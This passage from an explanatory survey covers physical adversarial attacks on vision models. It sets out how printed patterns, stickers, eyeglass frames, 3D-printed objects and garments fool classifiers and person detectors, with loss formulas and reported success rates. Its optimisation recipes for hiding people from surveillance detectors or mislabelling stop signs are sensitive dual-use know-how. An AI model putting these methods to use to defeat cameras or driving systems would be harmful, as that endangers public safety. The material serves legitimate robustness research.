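Xᵏ is a clean picture, Xᵏadv is the attacked version and yᵏ is the correct label. T is the transformation, here printing, photographing and cropping. C is 1 if the network gives the correct label and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator counts the pictures that the network labelled correctly when clean and wrongly after the digital attack. The numerator counts how many of those it labelled correctly after T. If 80 attacks work digitally and the network labels 20 of those pictures correctly in the photographs, the destruction rate is 25%.

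Each test used 102 pictures, drawn at random in the "random" tests. For the "selected" tests, the researchers chose pictures that the network labelled correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack, with a confidence of at least 0.8. The budget ε is on the 0–255 scale.

| Budget ε | One step: random | One step: selected | Iterated: random | Iterated: selected | Least likely: random | Least likely: selected |
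|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 64.7% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 77.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 71.7% | 80.8% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

The attack that worked best on digital files worked worst after the images were printed and photographed. With a budget of 16 and randomly chosen pictures, the least-likely attack cut the network's accuracy to 1.0% on the files but only to 60.0% on the photographs. The one-step attack cut accuracy to 36.3% on the files and 36.4% on the photographs.

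Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy. Their results support this. Selecting the images that the classifier got wrong most confidently in digital form helped the one-step attack at every budget, but made both iterated attacks more fragile. Iterated attacks apparently reach high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel values that do not survive printing.

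The destruction rate counts any wrong label as survival, so it does not show how often the least-likely label itself survived. Photography also causes errors without any attack, which may account for some of the "surviving" attacks. In the selected test of the least-likely attack with a budget of 2, the network labelled 93.1% of the attacked photographs correctly and 92.2% of the clean ones, so the attack no longer had a visible effect.

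To find out which losses mattered most, the researchers applied simple digital distortions to 1,000 pictures attacked with a budget of 16. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step and ordinary iterated attacks, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80–90% for the iterated methods. For faint patterns, losing fine detail seems to matter much more than an even shift in tone.

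### Printing during the optimisation

Kurakin and colleagues regarded their success rates as a lower bound because an attacker could account for the printer and camera. Xu, Szyller and colleagues did this in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024). At each step of computing the attack, they printed the current pictures, photographed them and ran the classifier on the photographs. They then updated the digital file as if printing and photographing had changed nothing, a shortcut called a *straight-through estimator*. It works because brightening a pixel in the file should also brighten it in the photograph. The gradient's size may be wrong, but its sign should be right, and PGD uses only the sign.

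ResNet-50 correctly labelled five of six clean test pictures, both as files and as photographs. After ordinary PGD with a budget of 4, it got none of the files right but still got three of the photographs right. When the attack accounted for the printer and camera, the classifier got none of the photographs right and three of the files, and the change was still imperceptible according to the paper. With a budget of 2, accounting for the printer and camera helped the attack only a little, and the classifier still got two photographs right.

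An attacker may therefore be able to adapt faint perturbations to a particular printer and camera, which qualifies the view that they cannot survive printing. The evidence is limited to six pictures, one office laser printer and one phone. Xu and colleagues call printing distortion "the major obstacle" to these attacks, but their experiment measured only the combined effect of the printer and camera. The method also required a new printout and photograph for every update.

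### Smooth patterns in printable colours

Sharif and colleagues designed their eyeglass frames with the same losses in mind. When they let a digital attack change the whole face, it succeeded every time, with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel on the 0–255 scale. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times as large. They therefore confined the change to the frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image, and looked for the pattern r that minimised

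Σ_{x∈X} loss(x + r, target) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The first term sums the classification error for the target person over a set X of photographs of the wearer. The other two terms, weighted by κ₁ and κ₂, penalize patterns that a camera or printer would reproduce badly.

TV stands for *total variation*, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(r) = Σᵢ,ⱼ √[(rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²]

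The formula compares every pixel with the next one horizontally and vertically. A plain area contributes nothing. In a fine checkerboard of zeros and ones, nearly every pixel contributes √2, while a pattern with one black half and one white half contributes only along the border. Penalising total variation therefore favours larger areas of similar colour. Blur and sensor noise do less damage to such areas. The penalty also makes the frames look more natural.

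NPS is the *non-printability score*. For a pixel colour p̂ and a set P of printable colours, it is

NPS(p̂) = Π_{p∈P} |p̂ − p|

The score for a pixel p̂ is the product of its distances from every colour in P. If p̂ is in P, one distance is zero, so the score is zero. The score for the whole pattern is the sum of its pixels' scores. To find P, Sharif and colleagues printed a large palette, photographed it and reduced the more than 10,000 colours in the photograph to 30 representative ones.

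The score only roughly measures how far a colour is from being printable. Suppose P contained just two greys, 0.4 and 0.8. A grey of 0.6 would score 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, while a grey of 0.3 would score 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, even though 0.3 is closer to a printable grey. Printers also shift colours that are within their range. Sharif and colleagues therefore mapped requested colours to printed ones, and used the map to choose the file values that would print closest to the colours they wanted.

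The researchers printed the frames on glossy paper with an inkjet printer, for about $0.22 a pair, and attached them to real glasses. Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera, keeping a neutral expression and changing pose slightly. The tests used two face-recognition networks, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143. The last column includes only impersonations in which the network's confidence exceeded 0.85 for the 10-person network or 0.90 for the 143-person network.

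| People the network knew | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Digital versions of the frames had succeeded in every attempt on these two networks, though most of those attempts used photographs of other people. In the physical tests, wearer C's 80% came from a larger pair of frames that covered 10% of the image. Normal-sized frames never fooled the smaller network when he wore them. The researchers suspected that the network had come to associate glasses with him, since he was the only subject who wore them in its training pictures.

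All the printed frames used both penalties, so the results do not show how much each one helped. Sharif and colleagues note that they tested a narrow range of conditions and that a street camera would be harder to fool. Their follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), reports more robust and less conspicuous frames. Most later face-recognition attacks have been tested only in the laboratory. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites 26 studies with controlled laboratory tests and only four that tested complete systems, such as phone unlocking, under uncontrolled conditions.

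### Designing with measured inks

According to Shrestha and colleagues, later patch studies generally assumed a fixed list of printable colours instead of measuring their own printer. They say the same of Sharif and colleagues, who in fact photographed a palette printed on their own printer. Shrestha and colleagues used the 216-colour chart to restrict the colours of a decal during optimisation. The decal goes on top of a vehicle to stop a model from finding it in aerial images.

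They compared two sets of patches with the same 17 recorded settings. One set could use colours spaced evenly across the digital range, and the other could use only colours from the measured gamut. They optimised three patches of each kind and pasted them digitally into simulated aerial images.

Restricting patches to printable colours had mixed effects on the attack. The average success rate rose from 65.5% to 77.5% on DeepLabv3, a model that labels every pixel of an image, and also rose on two other models of this type. It fell from 55.3% to 43.4% on CLIPSeg, which picks out whatever object a text prompt names, and fell slightly on two of the four object detectors. These were digital tests, so the unrestricted patches kept colours that the printer could not have produced.

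The particular hues seem to matter, but the study does not explain why. Tests of eleven further patches did not support the explanation that the duller, smaller range of printable colours pushes the optimiser towards simpler patterns. Three random palettes with the same number of colours as the measured one, and similar lightness and vividness, had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%.

In a separate comparison on one model, other physical constraints reduced the success rate from 4.2% to 0.1%. The patches had to have coarse detail, smooth areas and a limited palette, and to resemble an ordinary design.

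The researchers then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances scaled to match a drone's altitude. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated altitude range, with and without the decal. For zero successes in n trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on the true success rate is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 21, the formula gives an upper bound of 13.3% on the attack's success rate. If the true rate were that high, 21 failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time. The simulated rate was 12.1%, which is below the bound, so the test doesn't show whether printing weakened the attack. The formula assumes independent trials, but the 21 pairs came from only seven poses, so the real uncertainty is larger. Shrestha and colleagues say they make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

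### Differences between cameras

A printed patch may work on one camera and fail on another even if both feed the same model. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) exploited this by computing attacks for one particular image signal processor (ISP) or lens, using a neural network to imitate the hardware. The paper reports that more than 90% of attacks produced the target label, while cameras with other ISPs or lenses were unaffected.

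In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to make a patch that would hide a person from a detector on any camera. They trained a network to imitate a camera's image signal processor (ISP), with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise reduction. Their program alternated between improving the patch with the settings fixed and changing the settings to make the patch fail, so the patch had to work even under the settings that weakened it most.

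They photographed each printed patch 20 times with each of two cameras and four phones. An attack succeeded if YOLOv5, the detector they had used in the optimisation, missed the person carrying the patch.

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (2019) | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 17.5% |
| New patch, no simulated ISP | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 70.0% |
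| New patch, random ISP settings | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 68.3% |
| New patch, worst-case ISP settings | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95.8% |

Even without a simulated camera, the new patch was far better than AdvPatch, an earlier person-hiding patch, so most of the improvement has some other cause. Adding random camera settings did not raise the average, but searching for the worst settings raised it by about 26 percentage points.

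These patches also withstood compression much better than the faint patterns that Kurakin and colleagues tested. Compressing the photographs as JPEGs reduced the full method's success rate only from 95.8% to 93.3%, and raised the rate for the version without a simulated ISP from 70.0% to 90.8%. The tests covered one detector and used 20 photographs per device, so one photograph changes a device's success rate by five points. The simulated ISP also left out exposure time, aperture and sensor sensitivity, all of which a camera may adjust when the light changes.

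## Making a patch work across angles, distances and lighting

In most physical attacks the camera or the patch moves, so the model receives different pixels from each new position. A pattern computed for one view can stop working at another. Printers and cameras also distort the patch, even when nothing moves.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) measured how distance affects attacks that were computed without allowing for it. They altered pictures of stop signs so that the YOLO detector would miss them, printed the pictures on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered by an iterated attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. The destruction rate rose from 32% at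 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres.

Attacks sometimes worked better from further away. Against a road-sign classifier, a one-step attack had a destruction rate of 70% at 0.5 metres and 22% at 1.5 metres. The destruction rate is the share of adversarial images that no longer fool the classifier once photographed, so a lower rate means a stronger attack. The test used only 30 signs. Lu and colleagues plausibly suggest that the patterns computed against the classifier were coarser and so showed up better from further away. If so, each pattern has a distance at which it works best.

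### How much detail survives

In a simple camera model, an object of width W at distance Z spans fW/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a patch 30 centimetres wide spans 1,000 × 0.3/10 = 30 pixels at 10 metres and 10 pixels at 30 metres.

Suppose the patch file measures 300 × 300 pixels, so that each printed pixel is a millimetre wide.

| | Colour values | Printed pixels per camera pixel | Narrowest visible stripe |
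|---|---|---|---|
| Patch file | 270,000 | – | 1 mm |
| Camera at 10 m | 2,700 | 100 | about 1 cm |
| Camera at 30 m | 300 | 900 | about 3 cm |

Narrower stripes blend into an even colour or produce a false, broader pattern. At 30 metres the patch covers 10 × 10 pixels, and a real lens blurs the borders between them. Turning the patch away from the camera by an angle θ multiplies its apparent width by about cos θ. At 60° this halves the width, leaving 5 × 10 pixels. If the software then shrinks the frame to a third of its width and height before inference, the patch is less than 2 pixels wide and about 3 pixels high.

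As the camera moves away, the patch and the sign shrink at the same rate in the image, so the patch still covers the same share of the sign. The model loses detail from both, and the attack works only if the coarse colours that remain in the patch affect the model's output more than what remains of the sign does.

### Expectation over transformation

When Brown and colleagues averaged over random changes of view for their toaster sticker, they were adapting expectation over transformation (EOT) from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. In the original method, the attacker looks for

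x′ = arg max E_{t∼T} [ log P(yₜ | t(x′)) ], subject to E_{t∼T} [ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε

Each transformation t, drawn from a distribution T, turns the digital pattern x′ into a picture that the model might receive. The target label is yₜ, x is the unaltered original, and d is the visible difference between two pictures. Unlike the sticker's objective, this one limits the visible change. The limit ε applies after the transformation because what matters is how much the picture changes, rather than the file. In practice, the paper replaces the limit with a penalty on the average difference.

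The program follows the cycle already described for patches: sample a batch of transformations, apply them to the current pattern, run the model, average the gradients, update the pattern and repeat. To reach the pattern, each gradient has to pass back through its transformation, so the attacker needs transformations with usable gradients. Many common ones have the form t(x) = Mx + b, in which every output pixel is a weighted mix of pattern pixels plus a constant. With z = Mx + b, the chain rule gives

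∇ₓ log P(yₜ | z) = Mᵀ ∇_z log P(yₜ | z)

For example, if an output pixel takes 75% of its value from one pattern pixel and 25% from its neighbour, its gradient goes back to them in the same proportions.

Averaging favours features that have the same effect in many views. Shifting a fine checkerboard by one square swaps black and white. A pattern pixel that should become brighter in one view should then become darker in the shifted view, so the two gradients cancel. A blob 20 pixels wide hardly changes when it shifts by one pixel, so its gradients add up.

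This also explains why a wider range of conditions needs a larger perturbation. As the samples become more varied, fewer changes help in all of them, so the attacker has to make those changes larger. According to the paper, an example that tolerates only rotation needs a smaller change than one that tolerates rotation, shifting and rescaling. Its flat images needed an average change per pixel of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ and its 3D objects 5.9 × 10⁻³, about a hundred times as much, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. The pixels of a patch can already take any value, so an attacker who wants a wider range has to accept a bigger patch or a lower success rate. Some ranges are too wide for any pattern. For example, no pattern would survive a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value.

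### The turtle and the baseball

The paper tested EOT on the Inception v3 classifier, with white-box access and randomly chosen target labels. It counted success at the classifier's output.

| Test | Views of each item | Given the target label | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, digital | 1,000 random transformations | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 simulated 3D objects | 100 random poses | 83.4% | 1.1% |
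| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

The 200 simulated objects were made by pairing each of ten 3D models with 20 target labels. Their success rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, because a minority of the objects worked much less reliably than the rest.

The simulated 3D objects could face in any direction, but the largest camera distance was only 1.2 times the smallest. The flat images rotated by at most 22.5° either way and varied in scale from 0.9 to 1.4. By comparison, a sign's apparent width triples as a car approaches it from 30 metres to 10. These results are therefore strong evidence about viewing angle for the 3D objects but weak evidence about distance.

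For the two printed objects, the researchers added random lighting, camera noise and colour errors to the transformations. Their 3D printer reproduced colours differently from one print to the next, so a fixed colour map like the one Sharif and colleagues used would not have helped. They took the photographs while walking around the objects and moving them up and down, so the views varied widely but were not a random sample. The classifier labelled unaltered prints correctly every time. When the attack missed its target, the classifier often gave a label related to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. The attack could recolour the whole surface of each object, a far larger area than a sticker covers.

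### Stickers on a stop sign

Simulated transformations cover only the effects that the attacker thinks of. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore added real photographs of the target object to the optimisation. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP₂), looks for the change δ that minimises

λ‖μ ⊙ δ‖ₚ + NPS(δ) + E_{xᵢ∼Xⱽ} [ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(μ ⊙ δ)), y*) ]

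Xⱽ contains photographs of the sign taken from different distances and angles and in different light, along with synthetic variations with altered brightness, cropping or geometry. The mask μ confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, and Tᵢ distorts the stickers in the same way as the sign in picture xᵢ. J measures how far the classifier f is from giving the target label y*. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the change small, and the second is the non-printability score.

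To position the mask, the researchers first computed a change over the whole sign, with a penalty on the sum of absolute changes. The penalty concentrated the change in a few places, which showed where the classifier was most sensitive. They then put a mask over those places, shaped to resemble graffiti or abstract art, and computed the final pattern inside it.

The researchers trained two small classifiers. LISA-CNN recognised 17 kinds of American road sign, and GTSRB-CNN recognised German signs, with American stop signs swapped in for the German ones. The stationary tests used 15 combinations of angle and distance, with distances from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres). For the moving tests, they fixed a phone to a car, drove straight towards the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame of the video. The table gives the share of pictures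 that the classifier labelled as the chosen speed limit.

| Attack | Classifier | Fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster of a subtly altered sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed in four of the five positions at 5 feet but succeeded in all seven positions at 15 feet or more. Like the road-sign result of Lu and colleagues, this shows that an attack can weaken as the camera gets closer. The angle reached 45° or 60° only at 5 feet, and the camera faced the sign directly in every test at 25 feet or more. Some of the successes were narrow. With the abstract stickers at 5 feet and 45°, LISA-CNN assigned a probability of 37% to the speed limit sign and 31% to the stop sign.

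The researchers cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they used roughly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the abstract stickers caused a wrong label in 90% of cases on LISA-CNN and 100% on GTSRB-CNN, but produced the target label in only 70% and 60%. The same group made the stop signs used in the failed attacks on YOLO and Faster R-CNN that Zhao and colleagues cite. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), which reported those attacks, argues that a detector has to locate the sign itself and can't place its box very accurately, so the sign's size and position within the box vary more than they do in a careful crop. Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version of RP₂ could fool detectors. In their tests the car only carried the phone, whereas later studies tested the driving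 systems of commercial cars.

### Cloth and curved surfaces

When a camera sees a flat sign from the side, straight lines stay straight, and a few numbers describe the whole distortion. A shirt also stretches and folds as its wearer moves. *Thin-plate spline* warping imitates this in two dimensions. The attacker marks control points on the flat patch and the places where those points end up on the worn shirt. The spline then gives the smoothest warp that carries every point to its new place:

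g(u, v) = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ² log rᵢ

Here (u, v) is a position on the flat patch, rᵢ is its distance from control point i, and g is its new horizontal coordinate. A second function of the same form gives the new vertical coordinate. The first three terms shift, turn, stretch or shear the patch as a whole, and the sum adds the bending. The control points determine the numbers aᵢ and wᵢ. Once the warp is fixed, every output pixel is again a weighted mix of patch pixels, so the attacker can add many warps to the distribution T and compute gradients as before. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) lists a T-shirt from 2020 that used this method, along with other attacks that simulated creases or covered a 3D shape with a repeating pattern.

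A warp only moves pixels, so the attacker needs a 3D model to work out which part of a sleeve faces away from the camera or where a fold casts a shadow. *Texture mapping* represents the surface as a mesh of small triangles and gives each corner a position in a flat picture called the texture. For each pixel on the screen, the renderer finds the triangle the camera would see there, ignoring any on the far side, then looks up the matching point in the texture and adjusts its colour for the light.

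*Differentiable rendering* uses a renderer that also provides gradients. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* did this by modifying a standard renderer. For a fixed pose and lighting, the rendered image is Mx + b, where x is the texture, each row of M holds the weights for one screen pixel, and b is the background. The modified renderer returned the texture position behind each screen pixel, and the program used these positions to build M. Every new pose needs a new M and b, which take time to compute, so the program reused up to 80% of the poses from one step to the next. Gradients for the shape are harder to compute because the edge of a triangle can jump from one pixel to another, but an attacker who changes only the colours doesn't need them.

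Adversarial textures designed with a 3D model can still overfit to particular viewing angles, transfer poorly to other objects and look unnatural, according to *AngleRoCL* (Ji, Fu and colleagues, 2025).

### Recent tests of distance and angle

Bagley and colleagues tried to make a patch keep working at different distances by removing detail that would be lost at a distance anyway. Their program divides the patch into clusters of neighbouring pixels with similar colours and gives each cluster a single colour. It redraws the clusters throughout the optimisation and replaces each pixel's gradient with the average over its cluster. On digital photographs of people, the YOLOv2 detector's average precision was 100 without a patch, 25.0 with AdvPatch (the 2019 patch for hiding people) and 16.3 with the better of two clustered patches. Clustering a patch only after it was finished was less effective,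 giving an average precision of 30.6.

In the physical tests, the researchers displayed the patches on a screen rather than printing them. They attached the screen to life-sized cardboard figures so they could swap patches without moving anything. They varied the distance from 2 to 9 metres and the angle by up to 45° sideways and 20° vertically. The clustered patches beat AdvPatch in most positions. All the optimised patches tended to weaken with distance, though their effectiveness varied widely between neighbouring positions. With real people, the patches failed in most of the tests that involved turning or moving to the side. The researchers also physically tested the patches on detectors they had not used in the optimisation, but left out the results because the patches transferred too weakly.

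Ji and colleagues studied how viewing angle affects patches drawn by a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion. The model can draw a "stop sign" with the wrong colour or shape that object detectors may still report as a stop sign. This appearing attack needs no pixel optimisation. The researchers generated 50 pictures for each of 15 descriptions and simulated views of them at one-degree intervals. For most descriptions, the detector's confidence was highest from the front and fell towards the sides. Asking the image model for a sign that was detectable from many angles made the results worse.

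Their method, AngleRoCL, applies the idea of EOT to the description. It learns a new "word", a list of numbers that the image model treats like any other word. Training simulates views from several angles and penalises those in which YOLOv5's confidence in a stop sign is too low. The attacker can then add the word to other descriptions. To test it, the researchers printed patches made by two existing methods, NDDA and MAGIC, with and without the learned word, and photographed them beside a road from a fixed distance at 15 horizontal angles between −70° and 70°. The table gives the average success rate over these angles, counted at the detector's output.

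| Detector | NDDA | NDDA with learned word | MAGIC | MAGIC with learned word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (used for learning) | 15.2% | 60.8% | 17.3% | 72.5% |
| YOLOv3 | 7.7% | 16.0% | 4.3% | 27.7% |
| YOLOv10 | 22.4% | 42.2% | 9.6% | 55.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.3% | 69.9% | 39.7% | 83.7% |
| RT-DETR | 56.3% | 69.9% | 42.7% | 89.6% |

The learned word helped on all five detectors, although the researchers used only YOLOv5 to learn it. The absolute rates probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers selected 25 matched pairs of patches for printing. In the digital test, with 100 patches per method, the averages rose less, from 23.8% to 36.0% for NDDA and from 26.3% to 32.5% for MAGIC. When the researchers optimised pixels directly for the same goal, the patches worked at the angles used in the optimisation but poorly at others. EOT does not guarantee that a patch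 will work for views outside the chosen distribution, and optimising for a few fixed angles may leave gaps within it too.

Yuan and Zhang (2026) tested distance and angle together with *AdvScene*, which builds a 3D reconstruction of a real place from photographs, attaches a patch to an object in it and renders the result from any position. To check the renderings, they printed targeted patches for seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs of each scene. They compared the patches' success rate in the photographs with the rate in renderings from the same positions, and with the rate in a simpler test that pastes a geometrically transformed patch onto the picture. They had white-box access to the model they attacked, a vision transformer.

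| Distance | Angle | Photographs | AdvScene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
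| All | All | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% consistency with the photographs, but this figure compares only the two overall averages, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. Within 3 metres, AdvScene was mostly close to the photographs, and far closer than the pasted patch at steep angles close up. Beyond 3 metres, it overestimated the attack's success rate by about 15 percentage points or more, and the pasted patch was more accurate. In the photographs, the success rate was highest at 1–3 metres and more than 45°, so it did not simply decline with angle, and the paper doesn't explain why.

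Yuan and Zhang then used renderings of 59 scenes to find out which parts of the optimisation widen a patch's range. Without EOT, patches had almost no effect away from the view used to compute them. Strong EOT widened the range considerably, but an even wider set of transformations did not consistently widen it further. Most of the benefit came from geometric changes such as perspective, rotation and scale. Simulated blur, noise and compression did almost nothing alone but helped across distances when combined with the geometric changes. Penalties for unprintable colours and rough patterns made little difference, but renderings involve no printing, so they can hardly show the value of printable colours. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed when the camera was too far away or too far to the side.

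Researchers have tested lighting much less systematically. EOT usually models it by multiplying all pixel values by one random number and adding another, which can't represent a shadow across half a patch or a reflection in one corner. The printed turtle was still classified as a rifle in photographs with very different lighting, and the stop-sign tests used both indoor and outdoor light, but neither study measured success at different light levels. Bagley and colleagues kept the light constant for their cardboard figures and found that patches on real people were still sensitive to lighting. AdvScene did not vary lighting, shadows or weather.

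## Patches that hide people and objects from detectors

A detector predicts hundreds of overlapping boxes for each picture, and a hiding attack fails if the detector still reports even one box around the object. Most research on hiding attacks has been about hiding people.

### From candidate boxes to detections

YOLOv2, the usual target in the early studies, reduces a picture to a grid with one cell for every 32 × 32 pixels. As Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) describe in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, each cell makes five predictions. Each contains the position and size of a box, an *objectness score* (the estimated probability that the box contains an object) and a score for every class. A 416 × 416 pixel picture has 13 × 13 cells, which gives 845 candidate boxes.

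The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, then removes duplicates by *non-maximum suppression* (NMS). NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. The usual measure of overlap is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 square pixels that share 60 have an IoU of 60/140, or about 0.43.

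YOLOv2 does all this in one pass. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, with one network scoring candidate boxes for objectness and another classifying the contents of the best ones. Wu, Lim and colleagues explain in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) that duplicate removal (NMS) makes both types harder to fool. Suppose three boxes cover the same person, with scores of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.64, and the threshold is 0.5. NMS keeps the first and deletes the other two. If a patch lowers only the first score, to 0.1, NMS keeps the second box and the detector still reports a person, so the attacker has to push all three scores below 0.5.

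The threshold also affects the reported success rate. If the best remaining box scores 0.6, a detector with a threshold of 0.7 misses the person, while one with a threshold of 0.4 finds them. Many studies therefore report *average precision* (AP), which covers all thresholds. It combines recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, with precision, the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100%, and stronger hiding attacks lower the score more.

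### The usual loss

Thys and colleagues minimised a sum of three terms, and many later attacks use the same form:

L = L_obj + α · NPS + β · TV

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the picture. TV is the total variation penalty that Sharif and colleagues used for their eyeglass frames, and α and β set the strength of the two penalties. The non-printability score (NPS) now takes only the distance from each colour to the nearest printable one, instead of multiplying the distances to all of them:

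NPS = Σₚ min_{c∈C} |p − c|

Here p is a pixel of the patch and C is the set of printable colours. The closer a pixel's colour is to a colour in C, the lower its score.

Only one box determines L_obj at any step. Once the patch has lowered that box's score, another box becomes the highest and the next step lowers that one. Wu and colleagues instead penalised all the boxes at once:

L_obj = E [ Σᵢ max(Sᵢ + 1, 0)² ]

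Sᵢ is the raw score of box i, which is positive when the detector finds an object there, and E is the average over photographs and random changes of view. Scores of 2, 0.5 and −3 contribute 9, 2.25 and 0 to the loss. The attack therefore gives the most weight to the boxes that the detector is most likely to keep, and none to those it would reject anyway.

### Cards, shirts and whole garments

Thys and colleagues computed their patch for YOLOv2. Later papers call it AdvPatch. During the optimisation, the program pasted the patch onto the centre of every person the detector found in a set of photographs. The researchers then printed it on a card about 40 centimetres square, which a person held in front of their body.

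They compared three objectives in digital tests, treating the detector's results on the clean photographs as correct, so recall without a patch was 100% by definition.

| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Lowers the class score | 77.6% |
| Lowers objectness × class score | 39.3% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.5% |

Lowering the class score tended to make the detector report a different object rather than no object. One patch computed with a class term came to resemble a teddy bear. The researchers published photographs and a video of the printed card but no success rate. They found that it worked quite well if the person held it in the right position.

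Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured physical success by printing patterns on shirts and filming people walking. Each video showed two or three people, one of them in the adversarial shirt. The team included thin-plate spline warps in the optimisation to allow for creases. A frame counted as a success only if the detector, with its threshold at 0.7, missed the wearer and still found a person in ordinary clothes.

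| Detector | Pattern on the shirt | Digital | Indoors | Outdoors | New places and people | Physical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | AdvPatch | 24% | 19% | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| YOLOv2 | New, without warps | 48% | 39% | 36% | 34% | 37% |
| YOLOv2 | New, with warps | 74% | 64% | 47% | 59% | 57% |
| Faster R-CNN | AdvPatch | 22% | 15% | 16% | 12% | 14% |
| Faster R-CNN | New, without warps | 34% | 27% | 25% | 25% | 26% |
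| Faster R-CNN | New, with warps | 61% | 50% | 42% | 48% | 47% |

AdvPatch's designers optimised it for a flat surface, so its low scores don't mean that the original card failed. The shirt worked well up to about 20° and about 4 metres. At 30° part of the pattern disappeared from view, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer capture it clearly. The success rate was 63% when the wearer ran on the spot and 32% when the wearer sat.

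These rates are per frame, and a surveillance system may need to detect a person in only one frame to raise an alarm. If frames were independent, a shirt that works in 57% of them would hide its wearer for ten in a row only 0.57¹⁰ ≈ 0.4% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure is higher, but a 57% per-frame rate is still far below what someone would need to walk past a camera undetected.

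Later clothing did better in some tests. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), which also modelled wrinkles, viewing angle and partly hidden patterns, reports success rates against YOLOv2 of 86.6% in digital tests, up to 100% in static physical tests and 77% in moving ones. The best physical result is higher than the digital one, presumably because the static tests were easier. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) addressed the drop in success at other viewing angles with a texture that can cover a garment of any shape. The team made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the printed cloth, so that a camera sees part of the pattern from the side or behind as well as from the front.

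### Patches that look natural

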